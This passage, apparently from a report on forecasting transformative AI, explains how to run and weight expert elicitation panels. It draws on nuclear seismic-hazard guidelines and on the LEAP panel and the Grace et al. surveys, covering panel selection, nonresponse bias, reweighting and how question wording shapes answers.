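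The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 guidelines avoid this by requiring the experts responsible for the model to leave out any interpretation they consider indefensible, rather than keep it at a low weight for the sake of inclusiveness. The commission warns that such low weights could lead to unforeseen results. In the calculation above, leaving out the outlier brings the average back to 1 in 1,000.

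The figure of one in a hundred could mean the share of colleagues who hold the view now, or the share who would hold it after hearing the case for it. The two are about the same for the intensity XII expert, but they could differ greatly for Karnofsky's five researchers in a hundred, who expect transformative AI much sooner than the rest. An informed community might mostly adopt their view or drop it entirely, and a weight of 5 percent would be wrong in both cases. To estimate informed opinion, the panel has to judge the five researchers' arguments as well as count their supporters.

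### Objections and replies

Nobody can directly check a panel's estimate of what a fully informed community of experts would believe, because that community is hypothetical. Hanks and colleagues, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes, point out that the only way to verify a study would be to repeat all of it with different experts, which nobody had done. The commission thinks running two full studies side by side would probably be prohibitively expensive. The National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions* (1997) praises the facilitator/integrator idea and the clear separation of roles, but says the reviewers were "not sure" that experts can truly assess the whole informed community's view on every relevant issue.

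The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answers that confidence has to come from the procedure, which requires suitable experts, the same data for everyone, open challenge, written reasons, and outside reviewers who follow the study from start to finish. In 2018 it added that if a quantitative test existed, nobody would need the study. That explains why there is no test, but it isn't evidence that the method works. A good procedure can prevent particular failures, such as an expert overlooking a data set, but it can't measure how far the panel's distribution is from the one the panel was trying to estimate.

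The commission also expects that, in theory, any suitable group of experts would produce the same result. The Livermore and Electric Power Research Institute studies give reason to test this, although neither followed SSHAC's process. Experts assessed the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, twice, about a decade apart. But six of the eight experts on the second panel had also been on the first, and they had new data, so the second assessment was an update and not an independent repeat. Even if two independent panels agreed, that would show only that the method gives stable answers, because both could share the field's mistakes.

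A second worry is that the facilitator/integrator could act as a "super expert" and overrule the people whose views the panel was meant to collect. The National Research Council raised this concern in its 1995 letter. SSHAC replied in its final report that integrators don't make the final decision on which model is best. On the panel's advice, they describe what its estimates have in common and where they differ, and they have to document and defend the result.

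This limits the integrators' power, but Budnitz and colleagues still allow them to reduce an expert's weight, or remove an expert, under carefully controlled circumstances. A fixed formula would also involve judgement, since somebody has to choose it, and the National Research Council suggested that combining views by judgement may be at least as valid as using a formula. The better safeguard is that each panel member documents her own interpretation, so readers can compare it with the final distribution and see where the integrators departed from the panel.

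Well-informed people also go on disagreeing, and SSHAC accepts this. Its process is meant to remove only the disagreement that comes from misunderstanding or from looking at different data. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a trial in the southeastern United States in which the experts began with fairly different maps of where earthquakes originate. After discussion, they found that some of the differences were only apparent, and they ended with one map that incorporated everyone's opinions.

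It is harder to estimate how much a hundred colleagues who weren't there would still disagree. A panel member who is sure of her view will tend to think that informed colleagues would come to share it, and so will underestimate the disagreement. The commission already suspects that experts' distributions are often too narrow, because people underestimate their own uncertainty. Choosing panel members who disagree should help, since they are unlikely to all expect informed colleagues to adopt the same view.

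### From informed experts to defensible interpretations

In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reworded the aim because it had found that people either ignored "informed" or took it to mean "expert in the field", and so treated a study as an opinion poll. This was understandable, since SSHAC had called the panel a "sample" of the community and the integrator its "pollster". The commission objected that a poll collects only opinions, while a study needs judgements supported by a line of reasoning from evidence to claim.

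Under the new wording, a study should represent the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". The experts first evaluate all the relevant data, models and methods that the wider community has proposed. They then combine these into one distribution, building new models if the existing ones aren't good enough.

The commission presented this as a clarification of what SSHAC had always meant, but it changes the question from what colleagues would believe, which is a hypothetical fact about people, to what someone can defend, which depends on the evidence. The answers differ when the evidence allows something that nobody has proposed. For the 2008 national earthquake hazard maps, the US Geological Survey used three models of shaking in the western states. All three came from the same data, and for one common type of earthquake they gave very similar predictions. The mapmakers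 decided that this agreement understated the uncertainty, so they added higher and lower alternatives of their own, which a count of published opinion would have missed.

The new aim is easier to work with because experts no longer have to guess what a hundred absent colleagues would think. However, someone has to decide what is defensible, so the result depends more on the people doing the study and their reviewers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usage still varies. Its 2018 guidelines keep the 2012 wording, while its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), which covers other technical subjects, gives the ultimate objective as representing "the technical community's views".

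### What carries over to AI

Budnitz and colleagues believed their principles would apply just as well to volcanoes, floods and climate change. The National Research Council found the generality of SSHAC's report "more apparent than real", although it was thinking of ordinary buildings, not other sciences. AI is further from the principles' original use than any of these.

The separation of roles should transfer easily to an AI panel. A researcher who thinks that larger models will be enough could argue for that view as a proponent, and a sceptic could argue that something is missing, while other people evaluate both cases. In the 2016 group, the same researchers listed the open problems, judged how hard they were and supplied the probabilities. The two questions would also transfer, and they take very little effort to ask. If most members of an AI panel gave 10 percent themselves but expected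 30 percent from informed colleagues, the panel's median alone would not show that difference.

The quantities being estimated are much less similar. Seismologists estimate a rate, and they have at least some data on each of its parts, such as where the faults are, how often they slip and how shaking travels. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, and the date depends on what people decide to do. A government that expects it soon may speed up the work or restrict it, so a forecast can change the date, whereas a hazard study doesn't affect earthquakes.

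Expert views also change faster in AI than in the study of earthquake hazards. One study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States ran from September 2008 to December 2011, and a Canadian utility hoped that its hazard model would last 10 to 15 years. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer within about a year. An AI panel that took three years might describe what informed experts would have thought when it began. A faster process with frequent updates would suit AI better, but panel members would have less time to become informed.

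Secrecy causes a more awkward problem, because SSHAC's idea of an informed expert depends on everyone seeing the same data. AI companies keep many of their training methods and results with unreleased models secret. Suppose a panel member has seen such results at work, gives a much earlier date than everyone else, and can't say why. She meets both conditions for an outlier, so the facilitators could justify cutting her weight even though she may be the best informed member of the panel. But anyone with only a hunch could also claim that a confidentiality agreement prevents them from explaining it. The organisers could try to get every member access to the same secrets. Failing that, they should state that their estimate concerns experts who know only the public facts, which may be much less than the companies know.

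Finally, a panel that weights views by their support in the community needs to know who belongs to that community. Suppose 30 in 100 researchers at the leading AI companies expect transformative AI within ten years, but only 3 in 100 of all computer scientists do. A lone panelist with that view would get a weight of 30 percent or 3 percent, depending on which group the organisers had in mind. Sharing information would narrow the gap if the two groups disagree because they know different things. It would help less if they disagree about what counts as evidence, such as whether rising test scores show that a system is getting closer to doing a scientist's job. Asking for defensible interpretations doesn't avoid the problem, because an engineer, an economist and a cognitive scientist may have different standards for what is defensible.

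## Who should be on the panel, and can they speak for the field?

A funder who wants the best available estimate of when transformative AI will arrive needs a few people with good judgement and different kinds of knowledge. If a government wants to know what AI researchers think, it needs a much larger panel, chosen in a way that doesn't favour one opinion. Karnofsky's six researchers could serve only the first purpose, since he had recruited the group around three friends. Many organisers want an accurate forecast that they can also present as the field's view, but the people best suited to forecasting aren't always those who best represent the field.

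### How many people

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, review the evidence on how to run small panels. Simulations and experiments suggest that five to twelve people are enough for a fairly robust average when everyone's answer counts equally. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can move the result a lot, and beyond twelve each extra person adds very little. The practical advice for the three established methods they compare is to recruit four to ten people, plus a few more in case some drop out. Larger groups are also hard to manage if members are meant to talk to each other.

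The benefit of extra members shrinks so quickly partly because experts share some of their errors. Suppose 30 percent of the variance in their errors comes from mistakes the whole field makes, and the rest is personal. Averaging cancels much of the personal part but none of the shared part. The typical error of a five-person average is then 66 percent of one person's error. It falls to 60 percent with twelve people and 55 percent with a hundred, which is about the minimum.

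A panel needs more people if it is meant to represent the views of the whole field. If one researcher in ten holds some view, a randomly chosen panel of ten has a 35 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. With a hundred members, that chance is negligible. But even then, if half the panel holds a view, the true share in the field could be ten percentage points higher or lower.

### Credentials and seniority

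Hanea and colleagues report that research has found no correlation between how well people judge uncertain facts and credentials such as citation counts or colleagues' recommendations. Choosing panellists by these credentials can also exclude people who know a lot but aren't prominent.

The studies they cite for this weren't about AI, and they don't show that knowledge is useless. Among people who all know a subject well, status may be a poor guide to judgement, just as height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall. Hanea and colleagues instead recommend choosing a panel with varied knowledge, ages, genders and experience, because people with different backgrounds may think about a problem differently. They acknowledge that the evidence doesn't show how to identify good experts beforehand or what the ideal mix would be.

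Early-career researchers are close to the newest methods, as the 2016 group was, and may be easier to recruit. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues found that people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee.

Senior researchers have usually seen more of the field, including promising methods that stalled. Few survey respondents can remember as much, since the median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest. But someone who has seen two booms end in disappointment may expect the third to end the same way, and anyone who reasoned like that in 2022 would have badly underestimated the progress that followed.

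The choice of panelists may not affect the forecast much. Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, which they define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. However, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that respondents to the first round of their survey, in 2016, had less time in the field and fewer citations than the people who declined, and that both traits were associated with more optimistic views on timing.

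Senior people also bring authority. A minister might ignore a forecast from ten doctoral students but act on the same forecast from ten famous professors. The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the monthly panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, deliberately invited the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. That makes sense for a panel meant to inform policy, but it makes the forecast more persuasive, not necessarily more accurate.

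### People who work at AI companies

Employees of the leading AI companies can use models months before the public sees them, and they know which experiments worked. Many also own part of their employer or have built a reputation on its methods. It is hard to say which way these interests push their forecasts, because a belief that transformative AI is close attracts regulators as well as investors and recruits.

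Other experts have interests too. A professor may have spent twenty years on an approach that deep learning displaced, and a think tank that studies the dangers of AI can raise money more easily when transformative AI seems near. The funders of panels aren't neutral either. Open Philanthropy, which made advanced AI a priority in 2016, helped fund both LEAP and the 2023 survey.

Outsiders find it hard to judge what an insider with a stake in the matter tells them. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was "close to solving" one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and that the result might come within a year or a year and a half. Later that year LEAP's organisers asked members when AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one. Members who thought it likely often cited his remark as strong evidence. Those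 who thought it unlikely mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company talk, and one quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. According to a report that one member quoted, a team of 20 had been working on the problem in great secrecy for three years, so outsiders had little to check his claim against.

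Insiders who do join may not be free to use what they know. LEAP's organisers say that several members skip questions on which they have inside information, so the panel loses some of its best-informed answers on the questions where they would help most.

To limit the conflict of interest, company staff could serve only as proponents, as in an earthquake study, and leave the judgement to people with less at stake. The panel would still learn whatever the staff are allowed to disclose. But few people who know AI well have no stake at all, so members should also declare their employers, shareholdings and funders. Readers could then check whether the forecasts vary with these interests.

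### A question without a profession

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that there were no experts, in the usual sense, on when transformative AI would arrive. AI researchers study how to build AI systems and economists study growth, but no established field studied this question. A machine learning professor who gives a date is therefore speaking outside her specialism. Karnofsky thought there was no expert consensus for or against his own forecasts. Grace and colleagues list his median date at the time as 2060. He didn't think people should wait for a proper field to develop, since transformative AI might arrive first.

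His argument helps explain why a distinguished record in AI research might be a weak qualification for a panel on timelines. The argument is less true now than in 2021, because organisations such as METR and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, employ people to measure progress and study where it is heading. LEAP's organisers invited Epoch AI's research staff but left them out when calculating the makeup of the policy-expert population, so the panel wasn't designed to represent these specialists.

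AI forecasting is a new field with its own bias, because people who expect little from AI seldom make a career of forecasting it. The 2023 survey may show the same problem. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the question may have raised people's estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more. The same ambiguity would apply to timelines. An organiser who invites only people who have studied the question can't tell whether their views come from what they learned or from self-selection, but leaving them out would exclude the people who know most about it.

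### How LEAP found its members

A sampling frame is the list of people whom the organisers might invite. Someone who isn't on it can't take part, however willing they are, so the frame decides what "the field" means before anyone answers a question. LEAP's organisers built theirs from four groups:

- Computer scientists, mainly the most-cited authors on AI, with some places reserved for people earlier in their careers and for lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two leading conferences.
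- Economists, mainly the most-cited authors on technological change and AI, along with members of a standing panel of prominent US economists.
- Industry staff, meaning people who had contributed to leading models or who did technical work at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- Policy researchers at think tanks that work on AI.

They added people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and sorted them into the same groups. When too few people joined, they extended the lists. The table gives each group's frame size before and after the extension, the number of people who completed at least one survey, and that number as a share of the extended frame.

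| Group | Initial frame | Extended frame | Participants | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All four | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The whole panel had 339 members, and some of the other 59 may have joined by referral. Either way, more than 90% of the people on the lists didn't take part. Policy researchers were three times as likely to join as industry staff. Pay of up to $2,000 a year presumably means less to an engineer at a leading AI company than to a researcher at a think tank.

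Referrals brought in another 172 invitees. Recruiting through members' contacts tends to fill a panel with like-minded people, so the organisers asked each person to suggest two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This takes almost no effort, and any small panel could copy it, but it still can't reach people whom nobody on the panel knows.

### Reweighting the answers

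Nonresponse bias arises when the people who take part have different views from those who decline. Organisers can't see the views of people who decline, but they often know other traits, such as their age and employer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares invitees with respondents on several traits. Respondents and invitees had similar experience and citations. Ties to effective altruism were more common among respondents, at 28 percent against 14 percent of invitees, although the organisers defined such ties broadly enough to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18 percent of invitees but only 8 percent of respondents.

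These figures imply that people with ties to effective altruism were roughly 2.4 times as likely to join as everyone else, and that top-lab staff were about 40 percent as likely.

The organisers corrected for this by raking, a standard method of weighting responses in opinion polls. To reduce the share of panelists with ties to effective altruism from 28 to 14 percent, the analyst gives each of them a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 1.19. To raise the share of lab staff from 8 to 18 percent, she then multiplies their weights by about 2.25 and everyone else's by 0.89. The second step moves the first share slightly off its target, so she repeats the cycle until all the shares settle near their targets. LEAP's organisers did this for age, experience, gender, continent and education as well.

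LEAP's organisers also gave each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight. Industry staff made up 36 percent of the invitees and policy researchers only 16 percent, but the two groups count equally. LEAP's "median expert" therefore comes from a population that the organisers constructed. Equal weighting is reasonable, but another organiser might have given computer scientists half the weight.

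Raking hardly changed the forecasts. Across the questions in the first three surveys, the median change was zero and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations of members' forecasts. Giving less weight to people with ties to effective altruism also made no meaningful difference, which is good evidence that they weren't driving the results.

The correction for lab staff is less convincing. Only 20 of the panel's industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If these 20 think differently from colleagues who were too busy for a monthly survey, or who knew too much to answer freely, giving them more weight increases the error.

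### Do the groups disagree?

A panel's mix of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers would matter much less if all four groups gave the same forecasts. LEAP's organisers compared every pair of groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold they used. They reported finding no systematic differences between the groups, despite the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company employees are optimistic.

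This is reassuring, but a test with so few people can reliably detect only large gaps. If 56 percent of all industry experts and 44 percent of all economists expected some event, a standard test with about 70 members from each group would miss that difference around seven times in ten. The organisers acknowledge that these comparisons have less statistical power because each uses only part of the sample. The result suggests that an expert's profession accounts for little of the wide disagreement within the panel, but it can't show that the professions agree.

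### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI drew on a much larger group, defined more simply as everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. This definition is closer to what most people mean by "AI researchers", and it gives a doctoral student with one paper the same standing as a laboratory's chief scientist. It leaves out economists, policy researchers and company staff who don't publish.

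Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 18,459 of the addresses worked. They consider their 15 percent response rate typical for a large expert survey, and put the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitees at about 10 percent.

The survey's organizers tried in several ways to keep opinions about AI from influencing who took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although it linked to earlier rounds, where recipients could learn more. The organizers offered everyone a $50 reward after a trial on a tenth of the addresses showed that it raised the response rate substantially. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it.

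To look for nonresponse bias, the survey team gathered public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Compared with the average invitee, people in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond, women 66 percent and people in Asia 84 percent. The team found that most such traits had little effect on forecasts. Academics and industry staff, for example, gave the same median risk of human extinction, 5 percent.

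Region was the exception, as respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Grace and colleagues report that in all three published rounds (2016, 2022 and 2023), this group expected it significantly sooner than people educated in North America. The combined forecast is an average with no weights for region, but response rates differed too little for this to matter much. If 40 percent of invitees came from Asia, they would have made up about 34 percent of respondents, and correcting that would move the average date by less than a year.

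The regional gap matters more for how organisers draw up a frame. Only 14 percent of the experts in LEAP's target population live in Asia, compared with 60 percent in North America. If the same 11-year gap existed among them, raising Asia's share to 40 percent would make the average date nearly three years earlier. This is a rough estimate, because people don't always live where they studied. Raking can't help here, because it makes the respondents resemble the frame, which may not resemble the world's experts.

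Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Forty-four percent said not much, 46 percent a moderate amount and 10 percent a lot. So more than half would not have given their own date as a fair summary of the field's opinion. A panel meant to speak for the field should ask members for both their own view and their estimate of the field's, as SSHAC's guidance recommends.

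Katja Grace led another round in 2024. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, still listed those results as "coming soon" in an October 2025 *FAQ* about its methods.

### Response rates in other surveys

Low participation is normal in this field. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) contacted 2,652 authors from two leading conferences in 2019, and 524 (about 20 percent) took part. Respondents had published less influential work than the people who declined, by a standard citation-based measure, and were more likely to be academics. This matches the 2023 survey, and LEAP also had difficulty recruiting lab staff. Surveys of AI experts thus seem to underrepresent industry researchers, who are the most likely to have used unreleased models.

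*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a completion rate of 40.4 percent, which can't be compared with the 15 percent of people who answered an unexpected email because it leaves out those who declined in person. The researchers approached people at conferences in 2018 and collected email addresses only from those who agreed to take part. Of those 406 people, 164 finished the questionnaire.

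### What reweighting can't repair

Raking works if, among people with the same recorded traits, views on AI don't affect who joins. Suppose organisers invite 600 academics and 400 company researchers. Forty percent of the academics and 80 percent of the company researchers expect transformative AI within twenty years, or 56 percent overall. If 8 percent of the academics and 4 percent of the company researchers join, regardless of their views, the panel has 48 academics and 16 company researchers, and about 50 percent of its members expect transformative AI by then. Weighting the answers so that company researchers count for 40 percent of the total brings the result back to 56 percent.

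Now suppose that opinion is evenly split in both groups, but people who expect transformative AI within twenty years are three times as likely as others to join, perhaps because they find the subject more urgent.

| | Academics | Company researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Invitees who expect it within 20 years | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, number who join | 36 (12%) | 12 (6%) | 48 |
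| Invitees who don't expect it | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, number who join | 12 (4%) | 4 (2%) | 16 |

The panel again has 48 academics and 16 company researchers, but this time 48 of its 64 members, or 75 percent, expect transformative AI within twenty years. Company researchers are underrepresented, so the organisers give each of them a weight of 1.6 and each academic a weight of 0.8. The weighted panel matches the invitees by employer, but the result is still 75 percent, because the same imbalance exists within each group. Also weighting by age, region or citations wouldn't help if people with short timelines were three times as likely as others to join, whatever their age, region or citation count.

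The error from nonresponse equals the share of invitees who don't respond multiplied by the difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' views. With a 15 percent response rate, as in 2023, a difference of 10 percentage points would put the result off by 8.5 points. A low response rate causes no error if the difference is zero, but the organisers don't know the difference. If half the respondents in such a survey hold some view, the answers alone show only that between 7.5 and 92.5 percent of invitees hold it. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires a judgement about the people who didn't respond.

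It is also unclear which way non-response would bias the results. People who expect transformative AI soon may be keener to talk about it, or too busy building it to answer a questionnaire. Sceptics may decline because they think the exercise is silly. Bostrom and Müller (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reprint the invitation they sent to the hundred most-cited AI scientists for the survey that Karnofsky later found most useful. They urged people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided, and warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered. No large survey since then has come close to a full response.

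Grace and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate their sample. Few respondents had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and only 10.3 percent had thought that much about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of these people had responded because of their views, they were too few to move the median far. But if people's views slightly affected whether they responded, the effect could still matter if it was widespread. For example, someone who has thought about the subject only occasionally may open the email because she suspects that AI is moving fast, while her more doubtful colleague deletes it.

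Organisers could test for this directly by offering randomly chosen invitees different rewards, say $50 and $500, and comparing their forecasts. If the larger reward brought in many more people and the forecasts stayed the same, willingness to join would probably have little to do with timelines. The 2023 trial came close to such a test, but Grace and colleagues later offered the $50 to the unpaid group as well, which was fairer to the participants but blurred the comparison. Organisers of a standing panel can also use forecasts collected before people drop out. The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23 percent between the first month and the second, so its organisers could check whether those who left had forecast slower progress in the first month than those who stayed.

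## How are experts' beliefs turned into probabilities?

Few researchers have a ready-made probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. Most work one out when asked, and their answer depends partly on the exact wording of the question, what they were just thinking about, and who is listening. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking that tries to limit these influences. The organisers write a question that all panel members will interpret the same way, help each member think it through, and record each answer before colleagues can affect it.

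### Deciding what would count

A good forecasting question comes with resolution criteria, which are rules the organisers set in advance for deciding how it turned out. Without them, two people who both answer 30 percent to "Will AI transform the economy by 2036?" may have different events in mind.

*Forecasting AI Progress* defined human-level machine intelligence as machines doing more than 90 percent of the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. An assessor could check this by going through the list and counting. Grace and colleagues required machines to do "every task" and gave no list, so a single difficult task could in theory delay the forecast date by decades.

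In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ross Gruetzemacher and his co-authors asked conference attendees when AI would be able to do 50, 90 and 99 percent of the tasks that people do for pay, at least as well as a typical person. For each level, respondents gave the number of years until they thought the chance of reaching it would be 10, 50 and 90 percent. The questionnaire didn't use the term "transformative AI", which the researchers took to mean AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Tasks aren't the same as jobs, since a system might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing any lawyers.

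The forecasts depended heavily on the threshold. In 2018 the median respondent saw an even chance that AI could do half of all tasks within 10 years, 90 percent of them within 25 years, and 99 percent within 50. Those answers allowed different narrow systems to do different tasks. If a single system had to do 90 percent of the tasks, the median rose from 25 years to 32.5. A journalist could have reported any of these figures as the experts' forecast for transformative AI. The 10-year figure matches the researchers' own definition, although they asked only what would be feasible.

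The events that are easiest to define precisely and check are often not the ones that matter most. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends a portfolio of questions, including some that resolve cleanly but are of doubtful relevance and others that are plainly relevant but hard to resolve. A panel on AI could ask its members about next year's test scores as well as about transformative AI, and use the test-score forecasts to learn something about their judgement.

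### Tasks and occupations

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about almost the same event in two ways. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. The other was about "full automation of labor", meaning that unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so once machines can do every task, full automation should already be feasible, or close to it.

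The combined forecast gave full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports that the 2016 round also had a gap, with a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years and of high-level machine intelligence within about 45 years.

Nobody knows the reason. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations had first considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have thought "automation" had to happen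 in real workplaces, although the survey's wording excluded this. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the full automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

The 69-year gap is much larger than the 11-year difference between respondents educated in Asia and everyone else. It also suggests that many respondents had no settled belief, since someone who had thought it through would have given similar dates for both events. A large survey can only report this inconsistency, but the people running a small panel can ask the same person both questions, show her the two dates, and ask which one she stands by.

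### Asking for a probability or for a year

Organisers can ask experts how likely an event is by a given year, or in what year it will reach a given probability. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half their respondents to each version. The first group usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, while the second gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The first group saw a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, and the second within 17. The two groups' forecasts therefore disagree on whether it is more likely than not within 20 years.

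Earlier rounds had shown the same pattern. This may be because people who must name a year by which the event is 90 percent likely have to accept that it will almost certainly happen, whereas people who are given three years can assign low probabilities to all of them. Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

The usual statistical treatment also assumes that the event will eventually happen. Analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. This curve always approaches 100 percent, so it can't represent a belief that there is a 30 percent chance the event never happens. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 15 of the 164 people who finished the questionnaire gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away. The researchers took this to mean "never" and left such answers out of the numerical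 analysis. That is understandable, but removing the people who expect the longest wait shifts the results toward earlier dates.

A funder planning for the next ten years should ask experts for the probability of transformative AI by 2036, because the decision depends on it. Also asking for the year by which they think the probability reaches 50 percent is a quick way to check their answers for consistency. An expert who says 20 percent by 2036 but 50 percent by 2034 has contradicted herself, and she can correct it immediately.

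### Questions that a later panel will settle

The panel's own later opinion will settle another of LEAP's questions, as well as the one about AGI. The organisers described three futures for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. They asked members to predict what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each future, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

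The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The panel's report originally presented this as the chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described it as the probability that panellists would choose that scenario. Neither description matched what the panellists had been asked to predict. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the problem, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after discussing it with the blogger titotal.

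As titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the three versions have different answers even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose a member thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85 of every 100 panellists to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20 to choose "rapid" anyway. On average, she should expect about 35 percent of panellists to choose "rapid" (23 percent of 85 plus 77 percent of 20). LEAP scored answers by squared error, which rewards giving this average, so her best answer was 35 percent even though she thought the chance of rapid progress was 23 percent.

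The same arithmetic can be used to work back from her answer to her own probability. If she had answered 23, with the same expectations about her colleagues, her probability of rapid progress would have been under 5 percent. But many members probably didn't do this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what it was asking for. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. Correcting the report's wording was therefore necessary, but it couldn't show what the members believed.

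The institute asked the question indirectly because it wants to score its panel, and in 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that even if a stubborn member would call progress rapid whatever happened, it is useful to know what that member expects other members to say. He also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the error doesn't undermine the whole report, but replies that you can't tell from one number whether a member is expressing a view about AI or about the panel. A member who expects half the panel to say "rapid" might think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or might think the panellists will answer at random.

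His remedy is to ask panellists directly how likely each scenario is, and then ask them a question the institute can score, such as which scenario most panellists will choose. This seems right. Researchers in earthquake studies similarly record an expert's own view separately from her estimate of her colleagues' views.

Bouchard also raised an objection that rewording the report couldn't address. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected much less progress still had to choose it, and may have taken the three scenarios as a hint about what was reasonable. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to estimate when the rapid scenario would happen.

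### Getting a number from one person

Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University has questioned experts about climate change and the cost of nuclear reactors. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014), he argued that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research and works only on topics where somebody has predictive expertise. People can know a great deal about a subject without being able to forecast it, and Morgan thought this more likely the more the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Experts may therefore be unable to predict when transformative AI will arrive, since that depends on political and business decisions as well as on technology.

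Morgan also warned against using words such as "likely". When members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the minimum probability they associated with that word, their answers differed by a factor of about 10,000. If six AI researchers agreed that transformative AI was "unlikely" by 2036, a funder would learn very little, because each researcher could have a very different probability in mind.

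His last warning was about mental shortcuts that make people overconfident. People judge how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, and once they have a number in mind they tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In 21 studies with over 10,000 questions, ranges that should have missed the truth 2 percent of the time missed it much more often. Physicists have been overconfident too. For more than two decades, the uncertainty ranges around the recommended value for the speed of light did not include today's best measurement.

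To reduce anchoring, Morgan asks experts for extreme values first and a best estimate last. In his example, a colleague about to drive to the airport says the trip will take 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, she remembers an hour-long trip that made her miss her flight, and raises her maximum to 65 minutes. If he had started with her best guess, she might have set her maximum only slightly above it and not remembered the missed flight. Morgan also likes to bring a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an expert's answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten that work, but more often the expert has a reason to distrust it, which is worth recording.

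For a one-off event, the same approach means asking for the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then the best guess. The bounds are hard to interpret here, because an expert who says "between 5 and 40 percent, probably 15" has already expressed her uncertainty about the event by saying 15. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for bounds, because it makes people consider reasons for a higher or lower number, but they use only the best guess in later calculations. They think it's sensible to expect that asking for bounds improves the best guess, but say this hasn't been tested enough.

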